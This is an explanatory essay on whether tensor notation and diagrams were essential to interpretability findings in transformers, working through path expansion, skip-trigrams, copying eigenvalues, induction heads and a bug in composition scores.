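# Which Interpretability Discoveries Depended on Tensor or Diagrammatic Formalisms

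## Tensors, diagrams and what it means for a discovery to depend on them

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out what algorithm a trained neural network has learned from its weights and internal activity. Researchers first described several well-known findings in this field using tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of indices, or the line drawings that physicists use to keep track of tensors. The most famous of these findings concerns induction heads, which are components of language models that help continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the same text.

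A formalism may sometimes lead researchers to a discovery, but they also use formalisms afterwards, to write up neatly something they first noticed in a plot. The equations in the finished paper look the same in both cases.

### Arrays and maps

A vector is a list of numbers, and a matrix is a table of them. A tensor of order three is a block of numbers in which three indices pick out each entry, T_ijk, and higher-order tensors use more indices. Programmers call any array a tensor, but mathematicians require more structure. Lim (2021), in *Tensors in computations*, traces three definitions that developed over about 140 years. The oldest is an indexed array together with a rule for how its entries change when the coordinates change. The second is a multilinear map, a function of several vectors that is linear in each one while the others stay fixed. The third is an element of a tensor product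 of vector spaces. Taylor (2024), in *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability*, treats tensors as plain arrays for practical purposes and adds that the array and the map are equivalent given a choice of basis.

For neural networks the array sense is nearly always enough, but the stricter sense matters in one place. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), an article from the AI company Anthropic that much of the field treats as a founding text, pointed out that the main working vector inside a transformer has no privileged basis. If one rotated this vector, and rotated every matrix that touches it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. A pattern in the vector's individual coordinates therefore means little by itself, while a statement about the maps acting on the vector still holds after the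 rotation.

### The product ⊗

For two vectors, v ⊗ w is the table whose entry in row i and column j is v_i times w_j. Most tables can only be written as a sum of several such products. This point is easy to miss, and a reader had to correct it in the first version of *understanding the tensor product formulation in transformer*, a short post on the forum LessWrong written to work out what Anthropic's formulas meant.

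For two matrices, A ⊗ W is a map that acts on a table X from both sides. A mixes the rows of X, W acts on each row separately, and the result is A X Wᵀ, where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. Take a text of two tokens, each with a vector of two numbers, and give each token a row:

```
X = | 1  2 |      A = | 1    0   |      W = | 1  1 |
    | 3  4 |          | 0.5  0.5 |          | 0  2 |
```

W turns a vector (a, b) into (a + b, 2b), so the rows of X become (3, 4) and (7, 8). A keeps the first row and replaces the second with the average of the two, so the rows of A X Wᵀ are (3, 4) and (5, 6).

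The other route builds A ⊗ W as one large matrix. The rule is to replace each entry of A with that entry times the whole of W, and to read X row by row into a single column:

```
| 1    1    0    0   |   | 1 |   | 3 |
| 0    2    0    0   | · | 2 | = | 4 |
| 0.5  0.5  0.5  0.5 |   | 3 |   | 5 |
| 0    1    0    1   |   | 4 |   | 6 |
```

The same four numbers come out. (Reading X column by column would put the factors in the other order, W ⊗ A, which is one reason formulas from different papers can seem to disagree.)

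The interpretability literature relies mostly on one tensor identity, called the mixed-product property. Applying C ⊗ D and then A ⊗ B is the same as applying AC ⊗ BD. In matrix notation, this is A(C X Dᵀ)Bᵀ = (AC) X (BD)ᵀ, which follows only from the associativity of matrix multiplication and the rule for transposing a product.

### Drawing the same operation

Roger Penrose introduced tensor diagrams in 1971. Each tensor is a shape, each index is a line coming out of it, and joining two lines means multiplying the matching entries and summing over that index. A vector has one line, a matrix two. The operation from the example looks like this:

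```
position ——[ A ]——[ X ]——[ W ]—— feature
```

In the diagram, two lines join shapes, so there are two sums, and two ends are left free, so the result is a matrix. No transpose is needed, because a line connects a particular index of W to a particular index of X, and the reader doesn't have to remember which side W is on. The mixed-product property is also almost obvious, because extra matrices on the left line stay separate from those on the right line.

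Diagrams help more with larger expressions. Taylor gives a sum over thirteen indices and ten tensors in which a reader can't easily tell whether the result is a number, a vector or a matrix. The diagram shows that it is a number, because no line has a loose end. The gain is slight for an expression with three matrices in a row, and Taylor recommends the notation mainly for operations on more than a few tensors. Rakhshan and Rabusseau (2026) go further in *Tensor Cookbook*, arguing that diagrams give shorter proofs of classical identities, rank bounds and gradient formulas. They say that none of the theorems they prove this way is new, so the book doesn't show whether diagrams help people make discoveries.

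Physicists developed these drawings for purely linear operations, so the drawings also need additions before they can represent a neural network. Element-by-element multiplication requires an extra symbol, a dot that stands for a tensor with ones where all its indices agree and zeros elsewhere. For nonlinear steps, Taylor draws a bubble around whatever the network must compute first, but using many bubbles removes much of the freedom to rearrange the drawing.

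### A transformer in one page

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. The small version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use in experiments, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. An embedding matrix W_E maps each token in the text to a vector of 768 numbers. Every layer reads from these vectors and adds its output to them, and the running sum at each position is called the residual stream. At the end, an unembedding matrix W_U turns the vector at each position into a score for every possible next token.

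GPT-2 small has twelve blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. Attention moves information between positions. Each attention layer has twelve heads, which work independently, and each head has four matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. W_Q and W_K produce a query and a key of 64 numbers for every token. The dot product of one token's query with an earlier token's key, after a fixed rescaling, measures how relevant the earlier token is. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one. These weights form the attention pattern A, where A_ij is the weight position i gives to position j. The head then computes a value vector for each token with W_V, averages the values across positions using the weights in A, and uses W_O to write the result back into the residual stream.

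Elhage and colleagues wrote the last three steps as Id ⊗ W_V, then A ⊗ Id, then Id ⊗ W_O, with Id for the identity matrix that changes nothing. The mixed-product property collapses them into

h(X) = (A ⊗ W_O W_V) X.

The formula separates the positions a head attends to from the information it copies. The product W_Qᵀ W_K, the QK circuit, determines the positions, and W_O W_V, the OV circuit, determines the information. The matrix form, A X (W_O W_V)ᵀ, shows the same separation. *Formulation*, a set of course notes by Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024), covers attention in both styles. In the plain style, the head's output at position i is a sum over earlier positions j of the number a_ij times the vector x_j W_OV, which also keeps the positions separate from the information.

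Neither form is a procedure for running the model. In GPT-2, with a full context of 1,024 tokens, writing A ⊗ W_O W_V out as an explicit matrix would take about 618 billion entries, while the two factors have about 1.6 million in total. The formula also makes the head look more linear than it is. The network computes A from X, so h is a linear function of X only if one freezes the attention pattern at the values it took on a particular text.

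The MLP layer processes each position separately. It projects the 768 numbers up to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function to each, and projects back down. The nonlinear function prevents the multiplying-through that makes attention tractable, so Elhage and colleagues mostly studied small models without MLP layers, an omission they called a major weakness.

### Four things "the formalism" can mean

Someone who credits a result to tensors may mean only a notation, with ⊗ or a drawing in place of sums over indices. They may mean an algebraic identity, such as the mixed-product property, that justifies rewriting one expression as another. They may mean a multilinear object, an array with three or more indices that the network's own weights define. The obvious example is the three-index weight tensor of a bilinear layer, an MLP variant that multiplies two linear functions of its input. Or they may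 mean a decomposition algorithm, which breaks a large array into simple pieces in the hope that the pieces are meaningful.

The last of these is where tensors differ most from matrices. The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a weighted sum of products u ⊗ v, and keeping the k largest terms gives the best k-term approximation. The closest analogue for three indices, the CP decomposition, uses products u ⊗ v ⊗ w and is much harder to work with. Taylor explains that even finding the smallest number of terms is NP-hard (no known method is efficient in general), so in practice people pick the number by hand and run an iterative search. Lim adds that computing two of the standard measures of a tensor's size is also NP-hard from order three upwards.

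A result can depend on one of these and not on the others. The attention formula uses a notation and an identity. The map it describes is technically a four-index tensor, because it takes tables to tables, but it splits into two matrices, so researchers can work with those alone. A researcher who slices a three-index tensor into matrices and computes their eigenvectors has used a multilinear object but no tensor algorithm. A paper full of tensor diagrams may use a standard singular value routine for its decisive step.

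### Why translation settles little

Any result derived with tensors can also be derived with matrices. Merging indices flattens any tensor into a matrix, and, as the lecture slides *Basics of Tensor Computations* point out, this unfolding reduces a tensor contraction to matrix multiplication. Failing that, one can write out the sums index by index. The LessWrong post makes the same point in the other direction, noting that any product of three matrices can be written as a ⊗ formula. If every finite computation can be translated, the existence of a translation cannot show whether the formalism mattered to a particular discovery or was only decoration.

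A translation may not preserve everything of interest. For example, a 2 × 2 × 2 array with ones at positions (1,1,2), (1,2,1) and (2,1,1) and zeros elsewhere has rank two however it is flattened into a matrix. The matrix can therefore be written as a sum of two rank-one terms, but writing the original array as a sum of products u ⊗ v ⊗ w takes three. Flattening keeps all eight numbers but changes the natural way to decompose the array, so if the interpretation lies in the parts, it changes too.

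A translation leaves open how much effort it takes, whether the original form led anyone to the next step, and what actually happened. Accounts of the effort conflict. Nanda, one of the principal contributors to the Anthropic article, later told newcomers to skim or skip its eigenvalues and tensor products, because they "have the worst effort per unit insight of the paper" (Nanda (2024), in *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*). Taylor often comes across papers and wishes they had used tensor diagrams, but grants that this may be a matter of taste. Both are talking about readers, and a notation that is hard to learn from a finished paper could still have been useful to the people who wrote it.

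As for whether the notation led to the next step, Elhage and colleagues claim that rewriting attention in ⊗ form brings out structure that was harder to observe before. They also say that most of their mathematical observations are not new, and they mention earlier work that expressed the same structure in a programmer's notation for index sums. So they are claiming that the ⊗ form makes the structure easier to see, which could well be true, but the algebra cannot establish it.

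A paper is a poor guide to how its ideas developed. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" starts with a transformer of no layers, then moves to one layer and then two, and each step seems to grow out of the algebra of the one before. Its statement of author contributions describes a messier process. The framework took shape over a year of conversation and experiment, and the team says it is impossible to disentangle who contributed what. Catherine Olsson had characterised dozens of neurons and attention heads. The team also had an internal website for viewing attention patterns and activations on real text, which they describe as very important to how their thinking evolved, though it does not appear in the article's argument. Experiments on large models informed the framework too, although the published analysis concerns tiny ones. The tensor notation may still have come early,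 but the order of the sections is not evidence that it did.

### Four questions and three verdicts

The same four questions apply to every case:

1. What did the researchers see first: a behaviour, a plot, or an equation?
2. Which steps used the formalism, and in which of its senses?
3. Can one rewrite those steps with ordinary matrices at similar length?
4. Has anyone reached the result without the formalism?

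The answers lead to one of three verdicts. The formalism is a restatement if it only rewrites a result. It has explanatory use if it organises, perhaps very well, the account of something researchers found by other means. It has working use if some step in finding the result relied on it and could not have been done with matrices for similar effort.

Working use is a deliberately strict standard. A team may have had its idea while looking at a ⊗ formula, but the case falls short if matrices give the same step in one line. The fourth question also needs care, because a second team that reaches the same result another way shows that the formalism was dispensable, but not that the first team didn't rely on it. If there is no second team, the reason may just be that nobody tried. The first question often has no good answer, since few papers record what their authors saw first. When a paper doesn't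 record this, the verdict has to rest on the mathematics and deserves less confidence.

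## One-layer transformers: path expansion and skip-trigrams

The simplest test of the ⊗ notation is a transformer with one attention layer and no MLP, the smallest kind of model in which Elhage and colleagues used it. Their models typically had twelve heads, a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and a context of 2,048. They left out biases and layer normalisation (a rescaling of each vector that mostly folds into the neighbouring weights), leaving a model simple enough to multiply out completely.

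"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" starts with a model that has no layers. The model looks up a vector for the current token and converts it directly into scores for the next token, so the whole model is the matrix W_U W_E. Because no information moves between positions, the model can at best approximate bigram statistics, meaning how often each token follows each other token, as "Obama" often follows "Barack". The same product W_U W_E also appears in every larger model.

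### One head in matrix notation

For a single attention head, the mixed-product property gave h(X) = (A ⊗ W_O W_V) X. With ordinary matrices, where each row of X belongs to one token, the same derivation goes:

```
compute values:      X W_Vᵀ
mix positions:       A (X W_Vᵀ)
write back:          (A (X W_Vᵀ)) W_Oᵀ
move the brackets:   A X (W_Vᵀ W_Oᵀ)  =  A X (W_O W_V)ᵀ
```

So the tensor identity amounts to moving brackets, which associativity allows. In a 2023 interview on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast about AI risk, Nanda explained the point without either notation, saying that matrices that act on different axes of an array can act in any order.

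### From layers to paths

For the whole model, let t be a table with one row per token in the text, containing a one in that token's column and zeros elsewhere. Write W_OV^h for the product W_O W_V of head h. The model is then a product of an embedding, an attention layer and an unembedding:

```
T = (Id ⊗ W_U) · (Id + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_OV^h) · (Id ⊗ W_E)
```

The lone Id in the middle bracket is the residual stream, which carries each vector past the attention layer unchanged. Multiplying out the brackets, as in school algebra, gives

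```
T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E  +  Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E)
```

Elhage and colleagues call this step path expansion. It turns a product with one factor per layer into a sum with one term per path from input to output. A model with twelve heads has thirteen terms. The first is the direct path. The Id on its left means it moves no information between positions, so it can only affect bigram statistics. Each of the other terms moves information from earlier positions through a single head.

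With matrices the expansion takes three lines:

```
X₀   = t W_Eᵀ
X₁   = X₀ + Σ_h A^h X₀ (W_OV^h)ᵀ
T(t) = X₁ W_Uᵀ = t (W_U W_E)ᵀ + Σ_h A^h t (W_U W_OV^h W_E)ᵀ
```

Nothing is lost, and the only rules involved are associativity and multiplying out a bracket.

Elhage and colleagues call tensors a "much more natural language" for attention heads because a head maps one table of vectors to another, and mathematicians call a linear map of that kind a (2,2)-tensor. The argument has some merit, since A ⊗ W_O W_V describes the head itself, whereas the matrix form has to include the table X that the head acts on. Once heads can be written on their own, one can write a layer as a sum of heads and a network as a product of layers, and expanding the product becomes an obvious thing to try. In matrix form, the factors accumulate on both sides of X instead, though a one-layer model has very few of them.

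Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) had already published the expansion in matrix form in March 2021, nine months before the Anthropic article. *Attention is not all you need* writes the output of a stack of attention layers as a sum over paths. Each term has the form P X W, where X is the input, P is the product of the attention patterns along the path, and W is the product of the weights. The paper treats the residual stream as an extra head, numbered zero, whose two matrices are both the identity. For a single layer this gives X plus one term P_h X W_h per head, the same structure as above apart from the embedding and unembedding. The paper also explains that multiplying from the left mixes tokens, while multiplying from the right acts on each token separately.

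Dong and colleagues used the sum over paths to study what attention can express by itself. They proved that, without residual connections and MLPs, a deep stack of attention layers drives all its token vectors towards being identical, at a doubly exponential rate. Elhage and colleagues credit this work with the same structure as their own, and call it the most striking example of earlier work containing their mathematics. They describe their own contribution as applying this kind of thinking to reverse engineering. That seems right, since the theorem gave no one a reason to examine what a particular head does with a word such as "keep".

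### Freezing the attention patterns

The expansion is exact for any text, but each A^h still depends on the text through a softmax. Elhage and colleagues deal with this by imagining running the model twice. The first run records all the attention patterns, and the second uses those patterns instead of computing new ones. The next-token scores are then a linear function of the tokens, so we can calculate exactly how much each earlier token added to each score through each head, and these amounts add up to the total. On AXRP, Nanda described the patterns as a kind of dynamic wiring that the model sets up for each text. Once the wiring is fixed, information flows along it.

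Freezing the attention patterns lets one study the OV circuits separately from the QK circuits, which determine those patterns. It can't show what would have happened if a word in the text had been different, because a different word might have changed the attention patterns too. Freezing also doesn't require the tensor product ⊗, since A X Wᵀ is already linear in X when the attention pattern A is held fixed.

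### Reading the tables

Multiplying in the embedding and unembedding turns both circuits into tables indexed by pairs of tokens. In the expanded OV circuit, W_U W_OV^h W_E, the entry for (a, c) gives how much attending to token a raises or lowers the score of c as the next token. In the expanded QK circuit, W_Eᵀ W_QK^h W_E, the entry for (b, a) gives how strongly the current token b attends to an earlier token a. Together, the tables describe patterns of the form a … b → c, which Elhage and colleagues named skip-trigrams, after the "skip-grams" of earlier work on word vectors.

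Some of the largest entries in the tables make sense only with outside knowledge. For example, "Israel … K → nes" begins to spell "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament. Other entries come from how the tokenizer splits text. " Ralph" with a leading space is a single token, but at the start of a paragraph, with no space, it splits into "R" and "alph". Some heads partly specialise in handling this split: at "R" they attend to an earlier " Ralph" and raise the score of "alph". One pattern reproduces the name of a LaTeX command after a backslash, and another completes an HTML escape code. A few heads are mainly positional, such as one that attends to the current token or the one just before it.

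The tables have about 2.5 billion entries each, and Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that they are hard to read. An entry may be zero for one head because another head already does the same thing. QK entries for different current tokens aren't directly comparable, because the softmax normalises each token's scores separately. The team selected the published examples, but also released the largest entries for several models without filtering them.

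Multiplying out also obscures a limit on what the table can hold, because the model builds its 50,000 rows and columns through a far narrower bottleneck. Filan asked Nanda whether ignoring that structure was dangerous. Nanda guessed that it mattered little, since most of what the bottleneck loses is probably noise, but granted that the method would miss flaws that a system had deliberately hidden there.

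### Copying, and how to count it

Most heads in the one-layer models use a large share of their capacity for copying. When such a head attends to a token, its OV table raises that token's score, and its QK table restricts attention to places where the token could plausibly come next.

Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to count copying heads without reading billions of matrix entries. An eigenvector of a matrix M is a vector that M only scales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. If M is an expanded OV circuit, a positive eigenvalue means that some weighted mix of tokens raises the scores of that same mix. A random matrix should have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, with many of them complex. The trained heads' eigenvalues were heavily skewed towards positive values, and by this measure 10 of the model's 12 heads were copying to a significant degree. Reading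 the tables by hand gave the same impression.

The products AB and BA have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so those of the full matrix, which has 50,000 rows and columns, can be computed easily from a 64 × 64 matrix. Computing them directly from the full matrix would be impractical. This fact about ordinary matrices was one of the most useful pieces of algebra in the one-layer analysis.

Positive eigenvalues don't prove that a head copies. A small example of the problem is

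```
M = | -1  -4 |
    |  2   5 |
```

Its eigenvalues are 1 and 3, both positive. Yet the first token, as the input (1, 0), produces (−1, 2), which lowers its own score and raises the other token's. This can happen because the eigenvectors are not at right angles. Elhage and colleagues raise the same objection and describe positive eigenvalues as showing copying "on average". They also looked at the diagonal of the table, which gives each token's effect on itself, and at how often a token raises its own score more than any other token's. Both measures agreed with the eigenvalues. This is unsurprising for the diagonal, because its entries always have the same sum as the eigenvalues.

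It is also hard to decide what should count as copying. In somewhat larger models, the team saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, rather than the tokens themselves, which helps the model choose a pronoun or verb form. The figure of 10 out of 12 is good evidence that copying dominates in this model, but weak support for any more exact claim.

### Why "keep … in mind" brings "keep … in bay" with it

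The tables also showed a kind of error that would be baffling from the model's outputs alone. Elhage and colleagues point out that if a single head helps the model complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also favour "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

Numbers make the reason plain. Say that the head gives "keep" an attention weight of 0.5 when the current token is "in", and 0.4 when it is "at". Say too that attending fully to "keep" adds 3 to the score of "mind" and 2 to the score of "bay". What the head adds is the attention weight times the effect:

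```
               mind    bay
after "in"     1.5     1.0
after "at"     1.2     0.8
```

The correct phrases are in the top left and bottom right corners, and the other two corners are errors. Attention weights are never negative, so to raise "mind" after "in" and "bay" after "at", the head needs "keep" to have a positive effect on both words. Both effects are entries in the OV table, which does not depend on the current token, so "keep" raises both words wherever the head attends to it. Changing the numbers can't fix this, because the product of the two correct entries always equals the product of the two errors (here 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.0 × 1.2).

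The rest of the model may compensate for the mistake. The direct path can make "bay" less likely after "in", but it does so whether or not "keep" came earlier. A second head could handle one of the two phrases, but the model might make better use of that capacity elsewhere. Elhage and colleagues think the errors are probably worth accepting overall. They found many such errors in the tables, including one involving a class from a graphics programming library, but did not measure how much the errors reduced prediction accuracy.

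The errors come from factoring attention into QK and OV, as *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2* notes. To explain them, it is enough to show that a single number from A multiplies an effect that is the same for every current token. The formula A ⊗ (W_U W_OV W_E) shows this, but so do A t (W_U W_OV W_E)ᵀ and a plain sum over earlier positions, so the explanation doesn't depend on ⊗. When Elhage and colleagues explain the errors, they drop tensor notation and write f(a, b, c) = f₁(a, b) f₂(a, c).

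That expression does describe a three-index tensor, with an entry for every possible skip-trigram, about 125 trillion in all. Fixing the first token leaves a table of rank one, like the small one above. The tensor's factors are products of the model's own weight matrices, so nobody needed a tensor decomposition to find them. A researcher who had the array without knowing its origin might want one.

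### What the tables leave out

A full list of skip-trigrams doesn't fully describe the model, because the weights in an attention pattern add up to one, so more attention to one earlier token leaves less for the others. Suppose that from the word "in" the head gives "keep" a score of 2 and the start-of-text token a score of 0, with nothing else in view. After the softmax, "keep" gets 88 per cent of the attention, and an effect of 3 on "mind" becomes a boost of about 2.6. If another earlier word has a score of 5, the share going to "keep" falls below 5 per cent and the boost falls to about 0.14. The model's output therefore depends on the combination of earlier words, which a sum of separate skip-trigrams can't capture.

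Elhage and colleagues mention in a footnote that attention depends on every possible source token. In the main text, they compare their understanding of one-layer models to what one gets from the weights of a giant linear regression. Nanda later cautioned in a list that the article somewhat overstates how fully one can understand such tiny models mathematically. The ⊗ formula doesn't correct this mistake and may even encourage it, because it represents all the competition between tokens with the single letter A.

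Within these limits, splitting a model into paths has a large, measurable benefit. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer, one-head attention-only models to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, then proved lower bounds on their accuracy. The brute-force proof runs a model on all 17 million or so possible inputs, which takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. A shorter proof splits each model into its QK circuit, OV circuit and direct path. The head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of roughly 3.4 for each step up, and copies whatever it attends to. Because of this split, and because position hardly matters, the proof needs to check only sequences with at most three distinct numbers. It takes about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer than brute force, and still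 guarantees 95 per cent accuracy on average, compared with a true accuracy of 99.9 per cent.

The splitting uses ordinary matrix products. The ⊗ sign appears in the derivation only as shorthand for copying a single position vector into every row of a table. The decomposition comes from earlier work, so this is not an independent discovery, but the savings would be the same in any notation.

### Whether readers need the tensor products

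Nanda gave much the same advice on AXRP as in the reading list, telling Filan that readers could skip all of the tensor product notation. Filan said he had liked it. Nanda liked it too, but thought it caused too much confusion for its benefit, and said the same of the eigenvalue scores, which Filan had also enjoyed. He based this on reports from people he had mentored, who would understand everything else in the article and then spend many hours on these parts.

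This informal evidence mostly shows that the notation suits people who already know some algebra. The eigenvalues and ⊗ also deserve separate treatment, because readers can skip ⊗ and follow the matrix version without missing any of the one-layer results. If they skip the eigenvalues, they miss the count of copying heads, which is a finding, and the reasons to be careful with it.

### Verdict: restatement

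The article doesn't record what the team saw first, but an equation came before the expanded tables, because producing them required multiplying W_U, W_OV and W_E together, which is an ordinary matrix product. The team then saw the copying and the "keep … in bay" errors in the tables.

The tensor formalism supplied a notation and one identity for collapsing an attention head into a single map and expanding the model into paths. Both steps would be about the same length in matrix notation. The search for large entries, the eigenvalue measure and the explanation of the errors did not depend on tensor methods.

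Dong and colleagues derived the path expansion earlier, without ⊗. They did not go on to find skip-trigrams, since they were studying expressivity and had no reason to look for them, so their work is a precedent for the algebra but not for the findings about language. Elhage and colleagues say that the rewriting revealed structure, and for them it may have. But the same step takes one line with matrices, so it does not count as working use of the ⊗ notation, which is a restatement for one-layer models.

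## Two-layer transformers: how induction heads were found and explained

In a one-layer model, a token's key depends only on the token itself and its position. A head can attend to "Smith" because it is a name, but not because it immediately followed "Doctor". A second attention layer removes this limit because its heads read vectors that already contain information the first layer added from elsewhere in the text. Elhage and colleagues found that small two-layer models use this mostly for induction heads, which find an earlier copy of the current token and predict the token that followed it.

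### The mechanism on a short text

Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Gain New Understanding From Simple AI* (April 2022) illustrates the difference with the text "Doctor Smith went to the store because Doctor". A one-layer model can continue with "Smith" because one of its heads learned during training to attend from "Doctor" to common names and copy them. If the name is the invented "Gigamuru", the head has no such association, but a two-layer model can still predict the name correctly.

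Here is a five-token version. It treats "Gigamuru" as a single token and includes the special token that marks the start of a text:

```
position               1       2        3          4          5
token                  start   Doctor   Gigamuru   slept      Doctor
previous token         start   start    Doctor     Gigamuru   slept
match with position 5  0       0        1          0          0
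```

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies information about that token. Position 3 then holds information about both its own token, "Gigamuru", and the token before it, "Doctor". In the second layer, the induction head computes its query from the current token, "Doctor", and its keys from what the previous-token head wrote. Only position 3 matches, so the induction head attends to it, and the head's OV circuit raises the score of "Gigamuru".

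Shifting the keys by one position makes the head attend to the token after the earlier copy. If the keys came from the tokens themselves, the matches would be at positions 2 and 5, and the head would predict a second "Doctor". If a match scores 5 and everything else scores 0, the softmax gives "Gigamuru" 97 per cent of the attention. When the current token has no earlier copy, the head attends to the start token. The value vector there is close to zero, so the head adds almost nothing.

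One repeated word is weak evidence about what comes next, so induction heads help mainly on longer repeats. On AXRP, Nanda gave the example of a forum post that quotes an earlier comment. If the quotation is 30 tokens long and the model recognises it after five, the other 25 become easy to predict.

### Expanding the attention scores

Let X₀ be the table of token vectors that enters the first layer, with one row per token. Let A and W_OV be the attention pattern and OV circuit of the previous-token head, and let W_QK be the QK circuit of a head in the second layer. Leaving out the other first-layer heads, the second layer reads

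X₁ = X₀ + A X₀ W_OVᵀ

and its attention scores, before the softmax, are X₁ W_QK X₁ᵀ. Since X₁ appears twice and has two parts, multiplying out gives four terms:

```
X₁ W_QK X₁ᵀ  =  X₀ W_QK X₀ᵀ                     no composition
             +  A X₀ W_OVᵀ W_QK X₀ᵀ             Q-composition
             +  X₀ W_QK W_OV X₀ᵀ Aᵀ             K-composition
             +  A X₀ W_OVᵀ W_QK W_OV X₀ᵀ Aᵀ     both
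```

The K-composition term explains induction. Each row of A puts its weight on the position just before, so multiplying by Aᵀ on the right replaces column j with column j − 1. The entry in row i and column j is then

x_iᵀ (W_QK W_OV) x_{j−1}

which compares the current token, i, with the token before position j. If W_QK W_OV gives high values when the two tokens are the same, the result is the last row of the table above.

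The other three terms can be zero. Suppose each vector has eight numbers, four for the identity of the current token and four, initially zero, for the identity of the previous one. W_OV copies the first four into the last four, and W_QK compares the first four on the query side with the last four on the key side. Without the first layer, the last four are zero, so the term with no composition is zero. W_QK doesn't use the last four on the query side, so the two terms with Q-composition are also zero.

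In a third kind, V-composition, an earlier head changes the information that a later head moves, but this does not appear in the attention scores. Nanda distinguished the three kinds on AXRP with the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". If earlier layers have computed at "of" that a city should come next, and a head uses this in its query, that is Q-composition. If they have marked "Tower" as a famous sight in a European capital, and the head attends to it for that reason, that is K-composition. If the head then moves "is in Paris" rather than "Tower", that is V-composition.

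A real model has many more than four terms. With twelve first-layer heads and the residual stream, each side has 13 routes, so every second-layer head has 169 terms in its attention scores. Nanda called the fully expanded equations a "godawful combinatorial explosion" that nobody could reasonably interpret. The expansion lists every way the first layer could affect the second layer's attention, but the team had to measure which ones mattered.

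### The same terms as a six-index tensor

Elhage and colleagues derived these terms with tensors. They wanted an expression for the map itself, without the text it acts on. That map takes in one table for the query side and one for the key side, each with a position index and a feature index, and returns a table of scores with two position indices. It therefore has six indices. They wrote each term as A_q ⊗ A_k ⊗ W, where A_q moves information between positions on the query side, A_k does so on the key side, and W combines the two sides into a score. With one row per token, applying the term to X₀ means computing A_q X₀ W X₀ᵀ A_kᵀ. (Their own definition has the transposes the other way round, which amounts to giving each reading position a column of A instead of a row.)

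The four terms correspond one to one:

| Tensor form | Matrix form |
|---|---|
| Id ⊗ Id ⊗ W_QK | X₀ W_QK X₀ᵀ |
| A ⊗ Id ⊗ W_OVᵀ W_QK | A X₀ W_OVᵀ W_QK X₀ᵀ |
| Id ⊗ A ⊗ W_QK W_OV | X₀ W_QK W_OV X₀ᵀ Aᵀ |
| A ⊗ A ⊗ W_OVᵀ W_QK W_OV | A X₀ W_OVᵀ W_QK W_OV X₀ᵀ Aᵀ |

The third row is the article's induction term, Id ⊗ A ⊗ W. (In the article, W also includes the embedding matrix on both sides, so that it acts directly on tokens.)

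The tensor form separates the two attention patterns from the weights, which makes variants easy to describe. For example, some two-layer models also have a head that attends a little further back than the previous token. The team presumed that this head serves to create a term A₁ ⊗ A₂ ⊗ W, with A₁ attending one token back and A₂ two. This term compares the token before the current one with the token two places before the candidate for attention. If "found in Berkeley" appeared earlier and the text has again reached "found in", the term matches "found" with "found" and supports attending to "Berkeley". The same term is hardly longer in matrix notation: A₁ X₀ W X₀ᵀ A₂ᵀ.

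A tensor diagram of the K-composition term shows why matrices are enough:

```
position i ——[ X₀ ]——[ W_QK ]——[ W_OV ]——[ X₀ ]——[ A ]—— position j
```

Every shape has exactly two lines, so the whole term is a chain of matrices. Removing the two copies of X₀ leaves three matrices: a bare line (the identity), the product W_QK W_OV, and the pattern A. Each has two loose ends, which accounts for the six indices. For a context of 2,048 tokens and vectors of 768 numbers, the full tensor would have about 10¹⁹ entries, but the three matrices have about nine million in total.

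Chris Olah, who led the Anthropic project, also treated tensors as optional. In the 2021 Stanford CS25 lecture *Transformer Circuits, Induction Heads, In-Context Learning*, he told students they could read the notation as tensor products or as multiplication from the left and the right.

### Composition scores, and an error in them

To find out which heads work together, Elhage and colleagues calculated how strongly each second-layer head reads what each first-layer head writes. For K-composition the score is

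‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖)

where ‖M‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. If the earlier head writes only in directions that the later head's keys ignore, the score is zero. For Q-composition W_QKᵀ replaces W_QK, and for V-composition the later head's OV circuit does. The team then subtracted the score they would expect from random matrices of the same shape. In 768 dimensions, matrices with unrelated directions score about 0.036, or one over the square root of 768.

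Most pairs of heads scored below the random level. The only significant composition in the published diagram was K-composition between one first-layer head and several second-layer heads. The first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token, and the second-layer heads were the induction heads. The team concluded that most of the other heads were roughly a larger collection of skip-trigrams.

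The diagram turned out to be wrong. The team had written a library to speed up calculations with large matrices of low rank, partly by using the fact that AB and BA have the same trace and the same nonzero eigenvalues. The library also swapped the factors when it computed Frobenius norms, where the rule doesn't hold:

```
A = | 0  1 |    B = | 1  0 |    AB = | 0  0 |    BA = | 0  1 |
    | 0  0 |        | 0  0 |         | 0  0 |         | 0  0 |
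```

Both products have trace zero and only zero eigenvalues, but the norm of AB is 0 and the norm of BA is 1.

For K-composition, the code should have computed ‖W_Qᵀ W_K W_O W_V‖, with W_Q and W_K from the later head and W_O and W_V from the earlier one. It instead computed ‖W_K W_O W_V W_Qᵀ‖ or another rotation of the same chain. Both products contain W_K W_O, which is large when the later head's keys read from where the earlier head writes. The faulty one also contains W_V W_Qᵀ, which is large when the earlier head reads the same directions as the later head's query. Induction needs both kinds of overlap, because the previous-token head copies a token's identity and the induction head uses a token's identity as its query. Olah explained in the correction that the faulty score therefore responded very strongly to induction and filtered out other kinds of composition.

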